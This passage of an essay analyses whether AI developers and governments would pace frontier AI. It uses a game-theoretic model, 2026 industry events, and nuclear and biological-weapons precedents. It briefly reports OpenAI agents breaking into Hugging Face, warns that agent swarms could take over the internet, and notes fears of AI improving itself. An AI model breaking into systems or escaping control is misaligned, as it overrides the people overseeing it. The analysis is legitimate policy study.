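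This is conditional restraint, and the leader risks little by it here because its lead is small. If the lead were five times as large, slowing down would bring only about 0.337 even if the rival were certain to follow, so the leader would race. Tan's model suggested that a leader with a long lead can delay the danger the most, but in the present model such a leader also gives up the most profit by letting its rival catch up.

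Two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible in the middle range of risk because a firm whose rival races does best to race too. At lower risks, the threat doesn't sustain pacing because the firms would rather race anyway.

### Pausing alone

Tan's follower gained nothing by waiting because its rival was certain to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can choose, and it also wants to survive. Suppose two firms are level with each other and with safety research, and one pauses. The other firm alone now determines the danger. It knows it can secure at least the value of racing later, so it has future profits to protect and may wait for safety research to advance before it moves, which would also protect the firm that paused.

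Pausing therefore guarantees a firm a better minimum payoff than racing would. That gives each firm more to lose at an earlier date, which makes the same argument stronger at that date. Fudenberg and Koh repeat this reasoning to find a minimum payoff for both firms, and use it to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The result requires safety research to move at more than half of full speed and firms to discount future profits heavily enough. The limit may still be high, but it shows that a rival's self-interest can give a firm some protection without any agreement.

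This protection is weaker if AI is already far ahead of safety research. In the pacing pattern, the leader then keeps racing, because a pause would give up too much growth and its existing systems would still be dangerous.

### What the model assumes

Real developers don't know the risk. With the figures above, a firm that puts it at 3% a year will race while a rival that puts it at 10% is willing to pace. There are also more than two developers, so one that slows down has to worry about several others.

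Safety research is assumed here to advance at a fixed speed, but a slowdown could speed it up or hold it back. If a firm that slowed down moved its staff to safety research and raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%, and its rival would be readier to follow. But safety research may need more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

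Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a firm in their model loses profits gradually as it falls behind, whereas a state may fear conquest. If a state gained twice as much from its own progress and lost twice as much from its rival's, the cutoffs would double from 5% and 20% to 10% and 40%.

### Seeing whether the rival has slowed down

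A rival cannot respond to restraint it cannot see. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a rival learns of a model only when its developer deploys it, a time *L* after developing it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed for *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing too.

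The next table uses the same figures as before and discounts future profits at 15% a year.

| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing cannot last |
| 6% | About 8 months |
| 8% | About 2 years |
| 10% | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing attractive. At higher risks, a rival needs less warning of cheating because cheating is more dangerous to the cheater.

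Outsiders often learn about internal models only when a company chooses to tell them. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed in early September 2026, only days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could make pacing easier by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside each company. Amodei made a similar proposal that month. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods. Banks already work alongside government supervisors in this way. To support pacing, though, the evaluators would also have to tell rivals how far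 the company had got, which the company might consider a trade secret.

Governments would find this harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, according to Axios' *First look*. This openness would shorten the delay in the table, but it would also help a lagging country catch up.

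### What developers and governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 give some evidence of whether developers follow one another.

| Month | Step | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause unilaterally | Withdrawal of unilateral restraint |
| July | OpenAI pauses some training after its agents break into Hugging Face | Unilateral and temporary |
| July | AI company employees ask for tools to pace the field | Request for mutual restraint |
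| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Unilateral openness, with no limit on speed |
| September | Amodei calls for limits among democratic countries' companies, and for global coordination | Proposal for mutual restraint |
| September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Mutual and voluntary, covering safeguards |
| November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose agreed limits on capability | Proposal for mutual restraint |

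OpenAI's pause in July is the clearest case of a developer unilaterally stopping some of its work, but a poor test of whether others would follow. OpenAI was dealing with its own security failure, so its competitors could reasonably see the pause as a delay for OpenAI rather than an invitation to pause too.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, and by the next day more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. The AI Daily Brief noted a further objection, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could, in theory, stop themselves.

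The signatories could reasonably reply that a company in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. But that doesn't explain why a company would resist being observed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Audits that applied to every company would have made pacing easier to sustain.

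In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

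Amodei's essay followed within days. He was worried about the break-in at Hugging Face, and warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He was also worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors. But the call that Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported was not for a halt to training, and the only step Anthropic took alone was to invite the evaluators in. Limits on speed would need coordination between companies, some of it legally difficult without government support.

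A competitor may agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse an arrangement that keeps it in second place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, by contrast, the leader lets its rival catch up before both slow down.

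The American government was reluctant to slow down. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. On 29 September he signed an accord with six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He called it morally binding, but it is voluntary (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

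The accord contains a possible example of rivals following. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. More generally, he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. As a chief executive, Amodei has an interest in the strategy's success. His account is also easier to believe about evaluators, which reduce a company's lead only a little, than about a long pause.

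Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in November. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that it was possible to build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. He proposed laws to pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving itself. Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

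Later that month Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure would be easy to game. If a company can hide its progress by gaming the measure, its rivals must again wait for its next release to see how far it has advanced.

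By early December, developers had responded to one another mainly with proposals and with steps that made their work easier to inspect. This fits the middle range of the model, in which each company would slow down if the others did, but it would fit equally well if the companies expected to profit from racing and found it useful to sound cautious.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Whether China would follow an American slowdown depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is and what they think they could gain from it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. As evidence to the contrary, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Bessent was predicting what China would do, and he may be right even if China is not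 racing now.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes one example of the industry lobbying mentioned earlier. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* declaring that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang may have believed it, but his advertisement is poor evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

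American policy could also affect what China decides. Many American policymakers assume that whoever reaches artificial general intelligence first will win, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on China. By slowing China down, the controls may give the United States time for a pause, whether or not China agrees to one. But they also give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that an American offer to slow down together is an attempt to keep China behind.

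The two governments have made a modest start. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each side learn about accidents that might otherwise stay secret, though an accident report would reveal much less than a report on a new model's capabilities.

The risk to the United States of slowing down first depends partly on what China could do with a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. If a brief Chinese lead would be tolerable, the United States could risk slowing down first to find out whether China would follow.

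*America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI unilaterally, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If so, the United States could slow down without falling behind for as long as its lead lasted. China would probably keep advancing meanwhile, but this would be weak evidence of its intentions, because a country that only wanted to catch up would do the same. Whether it slowed down or took the lead after catching up would be better evidence.

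## Past cases of restraint over dangers to the maker

Builders of earlier technologies also worried that their work might harm them. During the Second World War, American physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to end the nuclear tests that spread fallout over all three countries. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, partly because it might be unable to control their effects. Premise 3 is that a danger to the builder makes building less attractive, and these cases give some idea of how much that danger mattered to governments.

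### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. Enough heat might make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Their fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. This was a shared hazard because it could kill everyone, including the bomb's builders, without any action by an enemy.

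J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might blow up the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men decided they needed further experiments to be sure this could not happen. They did not stop work in the meantime. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they were worried about a German bomb and saw no option but to press ahead while trying to estimate the risk.

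Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei faster than it loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that met would react, which greatly exaggerates the danger. Even with that assumption, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered.

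The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter. But by the report's figures, heating a ball of air 57 meters in radius to a dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel. The Trinity test bomb of July 1945 fissioned about one kilogram. Even so, the report concluded that the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and it recommended more work.

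Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s, when it built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than Teller's team had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that without such data, nobody could strictly call ignition impossible at the time of Trinity. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not happen, and that his only worry during the test was that a component he had helped design might fail.

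### Compton's limit

Compton apparently remembered the matter differently. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. The calculated chance, he said, had come out slightly lower. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which would be about nine times stricter.)

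Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of ignition. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. But because Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, Kent infers that Compton probably did give the number and considered a risk of about that size the most he could accept. That inference seems reasonable, although it rests on one interview given fourteen years after the test.

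If Compton did refuse any risk above three in a million, then by Papenhausen's formula he treated catastrophe as about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good, rather than nine times.

The limit also leaves out the rival. If ignition had been possible, a German bomb could have caused it as easily as an American one. If the United States had stopped alone, the result might have been both Nazi rule and the same chance of a burning atmosphere, which is Tan's cancellation effect. Compton's preference makes sense only if American restraint would have kept a German bomb from exploding, perhaps because German physicists would have made the same calculation and stopped too.

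Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the idea that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a glowing star. But the reason Speer gave for dropping the project in 1942 was that the physicists could promise nothing for three or four years.

The United States went ahead with the Trinity test ten weeks after Germany surrendered, when there was no German bomb to forestall. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that a delay would have left President Truman starting the first day of talks at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a nuclear weapon. Hours before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

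Nobody held back in this case, so it cannot show whether holding back would have left the United States worse off. The builders responded to the danger by continuing to work while they looked for a calculation that would make a pause unnecessary, and the one they found was good.

### Why the calculation was possible

Calculations can be wrong, as they were for the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. The United States expected the hydrogen bomb to produce an explosion of about five megatons, but it produced fifteen. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which takes the example from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, explains that the scientists' model left out a reaction in lithium-7, which made up 60% of the lithium in the fuel.

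A mistake of this kind matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a safety calculation contains a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then at least ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit, even if the calculated risk is zero.

The argument about the atmosphere was less vulnerable to error than the prediction for Castle Bravo. Bravo's designers used a best guess, whereas Teller's team deliberately overestimated the danger and still found the air safe. Comparison with stars also supported that conclusion. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in stars, and that even in the sun it would take several million years to consume the carbon.

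Nobody can do the same kind of calculation for loss of control over superintelligence, because there is no known quantity, like the energy escaping from hot air, that has to exceed another for the builder to be safe. The atmospheric calculation found the test safe even under pessimistic assumptions. With superintelligence, the conclusion changes from safety to catastrophe depending on whether the builder chooses optimistic or pessimistic assumptions.

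The physicists' decision to go ahead is therefore a poor precedent for building superintelligence. Someone who applied Compton's standard would have to stop, because no one can show that the risk is below three in a million, or even below one in a hundred. But if an optimistic builder underestimates the risk, no one can prove him wrong with a calculation.

### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The decision was fully unilateral, since he did not wait for the Soviet Union or threaten to resume if it failed to follow. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put the decision into effect, limits American work to defense but allows as much research into offensive methods as defense requires.

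Nixon gave the danger of biological warfare as the reason, saying it had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An attacker who started an epidemic might not be able to keep it out of his own country, so Nixon came close to stating premise 3.

Other considerations also favored restraint. Biological weapons take days to act and depend on the weather, so they are hard to use in battle. They are also cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy, so a superpower had good reason to discourage everyone from making them. Above all, the United States already had nuclear weapons, which Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire would be the answer to any germ attack. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* also describes growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam, which made a gesture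 of restraint useful.

The American biological weapons program had just come to fruition after 25 years of effort when Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But even weapons that work well can add little to an arsenal with thousands of nuclear warheads.

The breadth of the decision also suggests that danger to the user was only part of the reason for it. Nixon renounced smallpox and plague, but also anthrax and agents meant only to incapacitate. Fear of an epidemic is a good reason to give up smallpox or plague, but a much weaker one to give up anthrax, which does not pass from person to person.

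The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and went on making them. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues write in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016) that the Soviet offensive anthrax program continued covertly for at least 20 years after the American and British programs stopped.

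One reason may be that Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of the program's civilian branch who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a lie. If so, Soviet officials never had a chance to respond to American restraint, because they did not know it existed.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

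The Soviet program soon harmed Soviet citizens. In early April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. The spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory that produced them, after workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and failed to replace it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Foreign scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list used for compensation. They traced where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle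 had died in villages further along the same line.

Investigators worked out the date of the release from the wind direction and the movements of five victims. The five had attended army reserve classes near the laboratory that began on Monday, 2 April, and went home each evening. That Monday was the only day before the first people fell ill when the wind had blown along the strip.

The best count of the dead is at least 66. Meselson and colleagues started with the 68 names on the compensation list, removed three because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths and that one article put the toll as high as a thousand. Because the hospital records are gone, nobody can rule out a toll above 66, but a thousand is hard to reconcile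 with the evidence from families and graves.

More people could have died if the wind had blown toward the city, though probably not the hundreds of thousands that Alibekov suggested to PBS Frontline. Between 1% and 2% of the workers at the ceramics factory in the path of the spores caught anthrax. Even if 2% of the whole city had caught it, that would have been 24,000 people.

Five of the people on the compensation list lived inside Compound 19, and five more lived in the army base next door. Most of the others were local workers and pensioners. The leaders in Moscow who had chosen to keep the program lost nothing in the leak, and they hid its cause and continued the program. President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

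The United States does not seem to have suffered for giving up its own biological weapons. No one attacked it with Soviet biological weapons, and its nuclear deterrent was as strong as before. Giving up the weapons also removed the danger of an American accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. A contagious agent that escaped from the Soviet program could still have caused an epidemic in the United States, but an American stockpile would not have prevented that.

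### Fallout and the test ban

Castle Bravo's unexpected power also helped turn fallout into a political issue. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited Pacific islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died within months. People near the test sites, including Americans in Nevada and Utah and Soviet citizens in Kazakhstan, received the highest doses, but some fallout reached everybody. Wiescher and Langanke note that the tests doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

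Fallout was therefore a shared hazard, but its harm was spread thinly. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which scientists still dispute. About 7% of the world's population then lived in the Soviet Union. If Sakharov was right and the deaths fell evenly across that population, a one-megaton Soviet test would kill roughly 700 Soviet citizens and 9,300 foreigners over thousands of years. A government that cared only about its own citizens alive at the time had little reason to stop testing.

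The nuclear powers stopped testing for a while. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend testing if the United States and Britain did. They kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November 1958, all three had stopped while they negotiated a permanent ban, though they had no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

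The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Sakharov had urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev had told him to leave politics to the politicians. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb in history, the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba.

The United States kept its word and lost time by doing so. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared a large series of tests. The United States was testing underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but it did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. The delay never put the American deterrent at risk, because the United States still had many times more warheads.

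On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy tried conditional restraint again. In a speech at American University in Washington, he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and he announced new talks in Moscow. Eight weeks later, on 5 August, the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

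Kennedy's 1963 pledge to stop atmospheric nuclear tests was probably not the only reason for that year's test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and they had been negotiating on and off for five years. The pledge also gave up little, because each side had completed a large series of tests in 1962. Compliance was easy to check, since atmospheric tests release radioactive debris detectable from far away, and the United States could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union had cheated.

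Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left such tests legal. The superpowers carried out more than a thousand of them over the next three decades. They had given up the tests that spread the most fallout but could still design new warheads. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, although the fallout also landed on their own citizens.

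### What the cases have in common

| | What restraint would cost | What the rival did | Was the side that held back worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First atomic bomb** | Possibly losing the race to Germany, or so it seemed in 1942 | Gave up early, mainly because a bomb would take too long | Nobody held back |
| **Biological weapons** | Little, because nuclear weapons could deter an attack | Signed a ban and broke it | Not noticeably |
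| **Test moratorium, 1958–61** | Slower work on new warheads | Prepared in secret and resumed first | Yes, by several months of testing |
| **Partial test ban, 1963** | Little, because tests could continue underground | Accepted the treaty | No |

Restraint lasted where the benefit given up was small or had a substitute. The first atomic bomb had no substitute, and its builders went ahead. The test moratorium, which included underground tests, lasted less than three years, while the treaty that allowed underground tests has lasted.

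However, these cases don't show whether the size of the prize or the size of the danger mattered more. The atomic bomb offered the largest prize, but physicists had also found almost no risk that it would ignite the air. If Bethe had calculated a 10% chance, Compton and Oppenheimer might well have stopped. None of the three cases combined a huge prize and no substitute with a catastrophe that experts considered likely, which is the combination many people see in superintelligence.

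Danger to their own people did not stop Soviet leaders from pursuing weapons. They kept making anthrax after it had killed Soviet citizens, and they resumed nuclear testing although the fallout would reach them too. But the Soviet Union could easily survive both dangers. A government that tolerates dozens of deaths or a slight rise in cancer might behave very differently if it thought its technology could kill everyone in the country, including its leaders. The two cases are also hardly independent evidence, because the same secretive government was the main rival in both.

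The test ban is the most encouraging precedent for AI, so it needs the most scrutiny. It left underground tests legal, and these gave the superpowers most of what they wanted from testing, with far less fallout. The ban on superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman propose would likewise leave less advanced AI legal. But less advanced AI would have to replace superintelligence about as well as underground tests replaced the banned tests, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence will not think that it can.
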